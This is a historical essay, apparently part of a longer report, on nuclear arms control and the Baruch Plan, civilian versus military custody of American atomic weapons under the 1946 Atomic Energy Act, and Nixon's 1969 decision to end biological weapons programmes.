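B gets 90 from arming secretly if the inspectors miss it and 10 if they catch it. So B will not keep a deal that gives it less than the average result of cheating, or less than the 60 it could get by throwing the inspectors out and racing. A can get 20 from a conflict if it has learned nothing about B's defences. This rises to 80 if its inspectors have seen everything. The table also shows a more discreet kind of inspection, which catches cheating just as well but raises A's result to no more than 40.

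| Chance of catching B | Least B will accept | Least A will accept | Total needed | Least A will accept, discreet inspection | Total needed, discreet inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 20 | 110 | 20 | 110 |
| 25% | 70 | 35 | 105 | 25 | 95 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 110 | 30 | 90 |
| 75% | 60 | 65 | 125 | 35 | 95 |
| 100% | 60 | 80 | 140 | 40 | 100 |

With ordinary inspection, the two sides always need more than 100 points between them. The lowest total is 102.5, when the inspectors have a 37.5% chance of catching B. If inspection is weak, A would have to give B too many points to keep it from cheating, and if it is strong, A would have too much to gain by attacking. With discreet inspection, a deal is possible whenever the chance of catching B is above about 17%.

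The model leaves out important features of 1946. It has no timetable, so it cannot represent Wallace's complaint about which side must disclose first, and A does not have to give up a weapon it already owns. The assumption that each side knows the other's strength is badly wrong for 1946, when American officials' estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb differed by more than a decade.

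Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off in principle. But the inspected state has to believe that the inspector is neutral. The Atomic Development Authority's inspectors would have worked for the United Nations, which the United States and its allies dominated at the time. Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in reality.

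### What happened in other negotiations

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on other arms negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. They reached no agreement on armies and aircraft, because conscription could quickly enlarge an army and factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Checking limits on either would have required inspectors, and the British feared that inspectors would discover how low their forces' stocks were.

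Iraq in the 1990s shows that a government may obstruct inspectors even when it has no active weapons programme to hide. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still kept inspectors out of some places. The office that had concealed the programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was meanwhile encouraging plots against him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons. An agreement limiting the machines a government uses to control its own people would send inspectors to similarly sensitive places.

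Both superpowers recognised the problem during the Cold War. An American intelligence estimate of 1951, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. A Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 described the same contradiction. In 1963 a secret paper for the American disarmament agency concluded that the Soviets worried mainly that inspection would reveal targets.

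New technology later made some agreements possible. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which could by then count missile silos without anyone's permission. Satellites were less useful for monitoring smaller missiles on mobile launchers, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of them, needed inspectors. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories, and the negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

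The 1987 treaty is good evidence for the theory because the countries and the missiles were the same as in the failed talks of 1980–83, but the method of inspection had changed. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, however, so the new method cannot fully explain the agreement. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders had decided their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide incompetence. The three sets of rivalries they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which indicates how much was at stake but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

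These methods would have solved only part of the problem in 1946. Plants that make bomb material are usually large, few and slow, which makes them easier to monitor than the work of turning the material into weapons. Satellites might have spotted the Soviet plants without foreign inspectors entering the country. But they would not have found a few finished bombs in a warehouse, and they would have given American bomber crews the target locations they lacked.

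### Did either government want a deal?

Fixing the timetable or the inspections would have achieved little if Stalin was determined to have a bomb, or Truman was determined to keep his. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a similar objection to arms control in general, arguing that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks we should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before working out how to enforce an agreement.

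Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and did not slow it during the talks. The historian David Holloway examined Stalin's telegrams in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it on 9 November. This was a real concession on paper, but Molotov's stated reason for it was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for saying nothing about control. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted a coherent alternative that would deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and warns against concluding that Stalin thought an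 agreement possible or even desirable.

Forty years later, according to the Wilson Center, Gromyko said he was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would keep American atomic weapons too. If Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the Americans did, no offer could have worked. If he refused partly because he expected Truman to keep American weapons, a convincing American offer might have changed the outcome. We can't determine which was true from a recollection made so long afterwards.

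The Carnegie Endowment (2005) partly attributes Stalin's refusal to his being close to having his own bomb. That is misleading for 1946, when Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. Stalin had much less to give up then than in 1949, but he still showed no sign of being willing to do so.

American leaders had their own reasons to keep the bomb. In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave Truman a paper, now in the U.S. State Department's published records, suggesting that the United States could use its head start to press Russia towards political freedom. By September he had dropped that idea and wanted a direct agreement with Moscow, but he was about to retire. Others valued the bomb as a cheap way to defend Europe after most American troops had gone home. Baruch's team preferred no treaty to a weaker one because they expected the United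 States to stay ahead for decades. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan.

Much of the lead that American officials were guarding did not exist. An American war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. The number was so secret that Truman did not know it until Lilienthal told him in 1947, and he was visibly shocked.

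Coe and Vaynman would say that even a government that values superiority should prefer to get the same advantages by bargaining, without paying for an arms race. But bargaining works only if the government knows roughly what its superiority is worth. American officials who expected a long atomic monopoly would have demanded far more for giving it up than it was worth to a rival who expected to end it in a few years.

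### Baruch's appointment and American politics

Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, passing over the officials and scientists who had spent months on the subject. He soon regretted the choice. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and he appointed friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers. He then told the public so often that ending the veto was essential that he left himself little room to give way.

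Other accidents made agreement harder. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946 and increased public support for secrecy. Byrnes had earlier kept sceptical members of Congress out of his diplomacy, and they resented it. Many scientists who supported international control were busy with the fight over who should run atomic energy at home.

Truman treated Wallace's criticism as a political problem. In a note of 17 September, held by the Truman Library (1946), he recalled telling his staff that Wallace had sent him "a great political document". He demanded Wallace's resignation three days later, after Wallace's letter had become public and embarrassed Byrnes, who was negotiating in Paris. When Baruch resigned in January 1947, Truman called the ten-to-nothing vote in the UN commission "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", although the Soviet Union, the one rival that mattered,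 had abstained.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking alone would have produced an agreement, though it might have changed the terms. If Truman had known how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, he would have had more reason to offer a deal that Stalin might accept. But the same knowledge could have strengthened the case for attacking first, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that solid intelligence about Soviet progress might have set off a war.

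### Was there a chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were enough causes for it to happen even if one or two of them had been absent. They think only very different circumstances might have led to international control, and they give five examples:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in world affairs, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
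- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and atomic forces, which makes an even bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead, or worry much more about an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

The last of these would have been control by one country over another, which no one at the United Nations intended. The argument that the failure was overdetermined also depends on the causes being separate, but Zaidi and Dafoe say they were linked. If the danger of inspection caused much of the distrust and political opposition, removing that danger might have removed them too. Counting the causes separately therefore makes the failure look more certain than it was.

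Others think the United States wasted an opportunity. The Nuclear Museum, introducing Acheson's March 1946 letter on the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, says the report offered a chance to avoid a nuclear arms race and that Baruch then amended it. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. If he is right, the Soviet Union never received a serious offer, and its rejection of Baruch's terms is little evidence of how it would have treated better ones. But that doesn't show that Stalin would have agreed to better terms. The earlier report also began with the survey of raw materials that he had most reason to fear.

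Soviet documents could narrow the disagreement. A government seriously considering inspection has to decide which sites to open, what to hide and what to ask for in return. If historians found that Stalin had ordered such plans, or had given his negotiators a fallback position, the case for a missed chance would be much stronger. The telegrams that Holloway describes show Stalin editing the wording of public proposals, which he would have done whether or not he wanted a deal. Evidence is also missing on whether Truman and the Senate would have accepted a timetable for giving up American bombs earlier, since nobody put one to a vote.

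Finding more documents about the atomic plan would still leave only one case to study. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that a single large shock might have changed the result, so they advise studying how people made decisions along the way and giving less weight to the outcome. Those decisions show that fear of inspection was real and that secrecy misled the American government about its own strength. They cannot show how much each cause mattered, or whether the odds of agreement were one in five or one in a thousand. But this one case does disprove the claim that a country with a monopoly on a powerful weapon will never offer to give it up, because the United States formally made that offer, on terms that let it keep the bomb until everyone else had complied.

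## Civilian control of the bomb: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and how custody changed

While diplomats at the United Nations argued over whether the United States should give up the bomb, Congress was deciding who should hold it at home. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the bomb from the army, which had built it, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. But by 1961 the stockpile had grown more than a thousandfold, and the armed forces held about nine-tenths of it.

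People use "civilian control" for three separate powers. The first is control of research and production, which covers who may study atomic energy, make bomb material and build weapons. The second is custody, or physical possession of the weapons. The third is the authority to order their use. A government can assign these powers separately. In the United States today, a civilian department makes nuclear weapons, the military keeps them ready, and only the president can order their use.

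The public argument in 1945 and 1946 was mostly about research and production. Congress dealt with custody in a few lines and did not address who could authorize the bomb's use. But according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, custody also gave the president practical control over its use, because the military could not use weapons it did not hold.

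### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

The War Department began work on a law before anyone had used the bomb. In May 1945 Stimson set up a committee to advise Truman on atomic energy, and General Kenneth Royall and a private lawyer, William Marbury, helped it draft a bill. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill, and on 3 October Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

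The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with two full-time executives, an administrator and a deputy. Serving officers could have sat on the commission or held either job, according to the Department of Defense's declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The commission would have owned all the raw materials, plants and patents for making bomb material. Anyone who broke its security rules would have faced a fine of up to $100,000 and a prison term. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the term as five years, while the Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* gives it as ten.

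May held one day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only a commission with sweeping powers could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected that the bill would extend wartime military control of their research into peacetime. Szilard and two other veterans of the bomb project, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion".

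Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress and appealed to the public. The movement's new Federation of Atomic Scientists could afford only a small office and one secretary, but the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions supported it.

May gave in and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a Chicago physicist, testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. A petition from the two laboratories added that the commission and its administrator would answer to nobody, not even the president, and could use security rules to withhold information their critics needed.

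Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a procedural move. Truman withdrew his support after John Snyder, one of his officials, advised him that the bill did too little for peaceful research. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then became chairman of a special committee, whose members spent much of November and December learning atomic physics with Condon's help. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill.

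### A military bill against a civilian one?

McMahon's supporters called the May-Johnson bill a military takeover, a lasting description that Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, says was not entirely true. The War Department wrote the bill, but it would have allowed either officers or civilians to run the commission. Bush and Conant, both civilians, had wanted international inspection of atomic energy since 1944. Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, two of the project's leading physicists, found the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. Much of the opposition in the laboratories came from dislike of secrecy and had little to do with who would guard the bombs.

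Congress also expanded the military's role in the McMahon bill. Groves complained that the bill's security rules were weak and that it gave the armed forces too small a part. He wanted the army to keep the bombs and the commissioners to work part-time, which he thought would attract more eminent people, according to the Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*. He lost on both points. But Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee, through which the army and navy could follow the commission's work. He told colleagues he did not want "a single closed door" between the commission and that committee or Congress.

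The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes added harsh punishments for giving away atomic secrets, which defeated part of what the scientists had campaigned for. The bill allowed the death penalty, although the scientists had objected to prison terms under May-Johnson, the bill it replaced.

### What Congress enacted

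The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners were civilians in effect, although the clause on them does not use the word, because they could hold no other job and an older law made army officers give up their commissions if they took civil office. Congress waived that law for one post, the head of the commission's Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces.

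The commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. It could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a borrower to build a weapon. The Act also made it a crime for any "person" to make or acquire an atomic weapon without the commission's permission. Congress defined "person" to include agencies of the United States government, so the ban covered the army as well as private companies.

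The act gave the armed forces a right to be heard through the Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult the committee on the manufacture, storage and use of bombs and keep it fully informed. If the committee thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either secretary could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

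Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress had to send it every bill mainly about atomic energy.

The secrecy rules covered all data on making or using atomic weapons and producing bomb material, unless the commission cleared the data for publication. Spies who meant to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see secret data. The commission could not share even industrial know-how with other countries until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. Any later treaty on atomic energy, however, would override the Act wherever the two conflicted.

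The act gave the president the strongest powers. Every year he decided how much bomb material the commission would produce, and the commission could make weapons only with his express consent. He could also order it to hand weapons over to the army and navy for any use he thought national defence required. Congress did not limit how many weapons he could transfer or require him to consult anyone first.

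### Truman keeps the bombs from the military

Truman had begun to reserve the decision to use the bomb for himself a year before he signed the Act. Stimson had approved the order to bomb Japan, which Truman neither wrote nor signed, and a wartime agreement had also required Britain's consent. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, replied that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that day that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

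The commission took over on 1 January 1947 and refused to leave any bombs with the army. The refusal made little difference at first, because the commission had material for 13 bombs that year but no assembled ones. Wellerstein estimates that preparing an atomic attack would have taken weeks. Even in 1948, the commander of the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried the bombs, expected a delay of up to five days before one loaded bomber could take off.

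The generals wanted custody because they expected to need the weapons quickly. In November 1947 the Military Liaison Committee told Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, that the armed forces could not be ready without "actual custody of the completed weapons". Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In May 1948 the two sides spent a week in New Mexico, visiting storage sites and arguing, but did not reach an agreement.

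The Soviet blockade of Berlin began on 24 June 1948, and Truman sent bombers to Europe without their atomic bombs. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, brought the dispute to the White House. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reconstructs the meeting largely from Lilienthal's diary. Forrestal asked for the whole stockpile and gave four reasons:

- Splitting responsibility between two organisations could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack.
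- Crews needed to inspect and handle the weapons regularly before they could rely on them.
- The armed forces could store the bombs closer to where they would need them.
- Military experience with the bombs would help scientists to design better ones.

Lilienthal answered that only his staff knew how to look after the bombs, and that custody was in any case a question of civilian or military control, which only Truman could settle. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, then compared the bomb to a product that improves when salesmen report customers' complaints. Truman gave him a cold look. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said, explaining that it killed women, children and unarmed people. Royall, now secretary of the army, complained that spending almost all the money for atomic energy on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use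 them.

Truman refused the request two days later. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Forrestal recorded in his diary that Truman also cited the coming election and said they might look at the question again afterwards. Truman was also angry with the army, navy and air force for quarrelling with one another and ignoring his instructions. His budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that it would be "a terrible prospect" to give atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*).

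The custody dispute also showed how little the government had decided about using the bomb. In May 1948 Royall asked who could order an atomic attack, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might do so on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. In September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, reserved the decision for the president, and Truman tacitly approved the paper.

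The president's sole authority therefore rests on this directive and later ones. In November 1950 the White House told reporters that only the president could authorise the bomb's use "by law", but *The President and the Bomb* finds that no such law existed.

### How the armed forces acquired the stockpile

The next steps toward military custody were small. In June 1950 Truman let the armed forces keep 90 bomb casings without nuclear cores for training. After the Korean War began that month, he sent more casings to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier. The cores stayed with the commission in the United States, and aircraft would fly them out in an emergency. By then the commission already relied heavily on the military to look after the stockpile. At one storage site, Baker, it had eleven employees, while about 500 military personnel inspected and maintained the weapons under its supervision.

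On 6 April 1951 Truman gave the military its first complete atomic weapons. He assigned nine bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, as the president's personal representative, and the air force moved them to Guam in late June. Truman had already decided on the transfer when he told Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor as chairman of the commission. Five days after the transfer order, he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* presents the two decisions as an unspoken bargain in which Truman showed support for the military while removing its most famous general. The timing fits that interpretation, although an unspoken bargain is hard to prove.

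Truman never gave the armed forces more than those nine. But in September 1952 he approved principles under which the Defense Department would have custody of all weapons overseas and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility". Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, put them into practice. That June he approved sending cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers to match the casings already there, and in December 1954 he approved storing complete weapons at air bases in the United States.

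| Year | Weapons held by the commission | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |
| 1961 | About 1,800 | About 16,200 | About 90% |

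The figures up to 1959 come from Wainstein and colleagues, and those for 1961 follow from Wellerstein's total of about 18,000 weapons. The commission held more weapons in 1959 than in any earlier year, but it lost its lead, mainly because almost all the growth in the stockpile in the late 1950s went to the armed forces.

For a few years Eisenhower tried a compromise. In August 1955 he ruled that the commission would keep custody of any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even at military bases. The commission sent custodians to live on the bases and guard the cores, but they depended largely on military communications to reach their headquarters. The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, complained that a civilian employee aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

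In 1956 the commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended the arrangement to every base. The Department of Defense history counts these weapons as still in the commission's custody, although military officers were guarding them on its behalf. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959 by giving the military custody of all the weapons at its bases.

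He had also prepared for a sudden war. Under an April 1956 order, all the finished weapons the commission still held would pass automatically to the military if any one of several senior commanders declared an emergency. From 1960 only the Joint Chiefs or someone above them could order the transfer, but by then the commission held far fewer weapons.

### Permission in advance

Eisenhower also gave some officers authority to use the weapons, which custody alone did not confer. He did this through predelegation, which is advance permission for commanders to use a weapon without a new order from the head of government. He began in the mid-1950s with nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers over North America, according to Burr (2001). A broader authorisation on 22 May 1957 let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly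 does not permit" a decision by the president. He approved detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. The public had no documentary proof of this until the National Security Archive published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

Eisenhower was uneasy about the policy. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his secretary of defense to brief the commanders so that they all understood the permission the same way. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that he also worried the commanders would pass the permission down the ranks, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

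Feaver and Geers set out the case for predelegation, which means authorizing the armed forces in advance to use nuclear weapons, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. A surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut communications, and the legal successors include cabinet members who may know almost nothing about nuclear war plans. Predelegation would let the armed forces respond legally, and the president could take back control once communications returned. It is also far cheaper than building a communications network that could survive every possible attack.

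The main objection is that a commander with this permission must be able to start an attack without anyone's help. If he did so improperly, his subordinates would receive an order that looked genuine. Instructions written years earlier may also be poorly suited to a real crisis. Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, though a president might well have preferred to wait.

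Feaver and Geers think the case for giving commanders advance permission is stronger for defensive weapons, which must be used within minutes and would explode mostly over North America. But the policy went further than defence. By 1968 one plan provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, and Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to only one of them. Up to seven senior commanders had permission to launch nuclear weapons at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these permissions in 1976, and it has not said whether any remain.

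### Why civilian custody gave way

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, describes the history as a shift back and forth between two kinds of control. Under assertive control, civilian leaders keep a tight hold on the weapons and leave officers little discretion. Under delegative control, they give officers the weapons and more discretion, and rely on them to follow instructions. The chapter titles of his book *Guarding the guardians* date the start of assertive control to 1945–47, its breach to 1950–52 and the change to delegative control to 1953–58. He finds a return towards assertive control in 1959–62, when the military's share of the stockpile was still rising. Both could happen at once because civilians can restrict the use of a weapon without holding it, for instance by fitting a lock that opens only with a code from higher up.

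Leaders move between the two because they want weapons that always work when they give the order and never go off without one. Feaver (2017) called this the always/never dilemma in a statement for a congressional hearing and warned that every fix may have unintended effects. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, other nuclear powers have also moved back and forth, depending on how urgently they think they might need to strike.

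Wellerstein gives three linked causes for the American shift in custody: a growing fear of surprise attack, a commission less willing to oppose the change, and new weapon designs that made separate custody impractical.

Fear of surprise attack is the best-supported explanation for the change in custody. Wainstein and colleagues point out that the Defense Department made the same arguments for custody in 1953 that Forrestal had made in 1948. By 1953, however, the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them. The commission estimated that a transfer order would reach its storage sites in twelve minutes, but the Defense Department thought this realistic only under ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays, which supported the department's view.

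But this fear better explains why presidents wanted the bombs near the bombers than why officers had to own them. The commission's custodians could have lived at the bases indefinitely, as they did for the largest weapons after 1955. Truman still wanted to keep nearly all the complete bombs in civilian hands after the Soviet test of 1949. Five months after taking office, Eisenhower approved the first transfer of cores to match the casings abroad, so the change of president probably mattered too. But Truman's principles of 1952 had already opened the way, and a Democratic successor might have done the same more slowly.

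The commission did become weaker. Lilienthal had treated custody as a matter of principle and brought all his fellow commissioners to the 1948 meeting to support him. According to the commission's own account, a 1961 paper attached to the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, recommended in December 1954 that it keep custody of the weapons at military bases, but the commission then agreed to give it up. After the spring of 1956 it made no concerted effort to defend civilian control. Yet the commission had never been able to refuse a presidential order. Lilienthal won in 1948 because Truman already agreed with him, and even a more determined commission would have lost to a president who disagreed.

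Weapon design at first made civilian custody easier to preserve and later made it harder. In early bombs, technicians inserted the nuclear core shortly before use, so the commission could keep the cores while the air force held everything else. This arrangement also let Truman give way in stages, transferring casings first and cores later. Newer weapons had the core sealed inside, so custody could no longer be split. Sealed weapons cannot explain the first transfers, since the early deployments of 1950–54 used separate cores. Wellerstein adds that engineers could have kept the parts separable if the government had still cared about civilian custody.

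### Did the Act work?

Congress kept production in civilian hands, but this did little to restrain the arms race. The scientists had feared that a military agency would build bombs without reflection, but the civilian commission built thousands of them. The president set its output each year, largely to meet military requests.

The Joint Committee was a real check, but it acted late and had only partial effect. In 1960 its members challenged an arrangement under which allied aircraft stood ready on runways with American nuclear weapons attached. The Defense Department said the United States still had custody because taking a weapon would require an act of force. Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, accepted that this might be true on the ground, but said that once "the wheels are up" American custody ended.

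Civilian custody probably did the most good between 1947 and 1953. For much of that time the United States had little to fear from atomic retaliation, and its generals were planning to use the bomb early in any major war. Because civilians held the bombs, the generals had to ask the president first, and everyone involved had a reminder that this was no ordinary weapon. Ross reports Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman's control helped prevent another atomic attack and establish a norm against using the bomb. That is plausible, but nobody can show that an American officer with a bomb in his custody would have used it without permission.

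Later events weaken the case for civilian custody as a lasting safeguard. Under Eisenhower, official policy was to consider nuclear weapons as available for use in a war as other munitions, and the military held thousands of them, yet nobody used one. Later presidents left the weapons with the armed forces and relied on orders, codes and military discipline to control them.

The Act gave no protection against the president. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists had complained that the commission in the May-Johnson bill would not answer to him, and McMahon's version gave him the final word on almost everything. This worked as its supporters hoped under Truman, who hated the bomb, but a president who wanted to use the bomb could have ordered the commission to hand over every weapon it had. Today, nobody else has a legal veto over a nuclear attack, so if the president orders one, only the people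 who would have to carry it out can stop it. A custody rule for armed robots would have the same gap if the ruler could waive it alone.

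## Biological weapons: a ban on a weapon judged of little use, without inspection

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the United States' working biological weapons without asking any rival for anything in return. These weapons spread living microbes, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax, to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. In 1972 governments agreed to a worldwide ban with no inspectors.

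In 1946 the United States had refused to give up the atomic bomb without inspection. The usual explanation for why it accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspection is that the forces that held them did not expect them to be much use. The American papers of 1969 largely support this, but they also show that officials feared what others could do with the same weapons.

### The review of 1969

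Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study in May. That summer a panel of the president's science advisers recommended renouncing biological weapons and destroying the stockpile. Lee DuBridge, the chief science adviser, repeated the advice in an October memorandum that Wampler (2001) published in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Kissinger also received papers from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague, arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use.

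The scientists' main objections were delay, unreliability and persistence. Microbes take days or weeks to make people ill. DuBridge reckoned that an attack might go unnoticed for two weeks and that retaliation would take two more. If the enemy's troops then took another two weeks to fall ill, the retaliation would take effect six weeks after the attack. Wind can scatter microbes and sunlight can kill them, so a commander could not predict how many people a cloud would infect, or be sure it would not infect his own side. Some agents also persist. Britain tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a Scottish island, in 1942 and 1943, and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

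In October, *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* (later published by the Office of the Historian) summed up the study and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. Incapacitating agents might help against a poor country that had no defences and could not retaliate, but only if the United States used them first. Stockpiles were also hard to maintain because the agents decayed. Replacing the wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

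The staff set out four options:

- keep a full range of biological weapons
- keep only the incapacitating ones
- keep no weapons, but continue research on both attack and defence
- limit research to defence.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the last option. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, defended the weapons when the council met on 18 November, according to minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014). He said that their main value was as a deterrent, and that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, he said, but would need two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. He added that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. Later in the meeting, however,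 he said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal defensive research programme.

Laird wanted to renounce biological weapons partly to protect chemical weapons, which he considered a necessary deterrent. "People who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare," he complained at the meeting, and he asked the government to stop treating the two as one subject. The evening before, he had told Kissinger by telephone that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research.

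Kissinger recommended the defence-only option to Nixon. His notes for an October meeting, which the same office published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, gave the further reason that any other choice would force the United States to oppose a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. According to the notes, the country "could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use" if the research continued and the factory was kept ready. So at that stage officials were considering a renunciation they could reverse.

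In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, told Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and endorsed the principles of the British draft. The United States kept its chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. Nixon said publicly that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

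The order also allowed research into the offensive side of biological weapons where scientists needed it to plan a defence. Officials had asked on 30 October for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019). The order distinguished the two only by the purpose of the work, which outsiders would find hard to judge.

### Were toxins chemical or biological?

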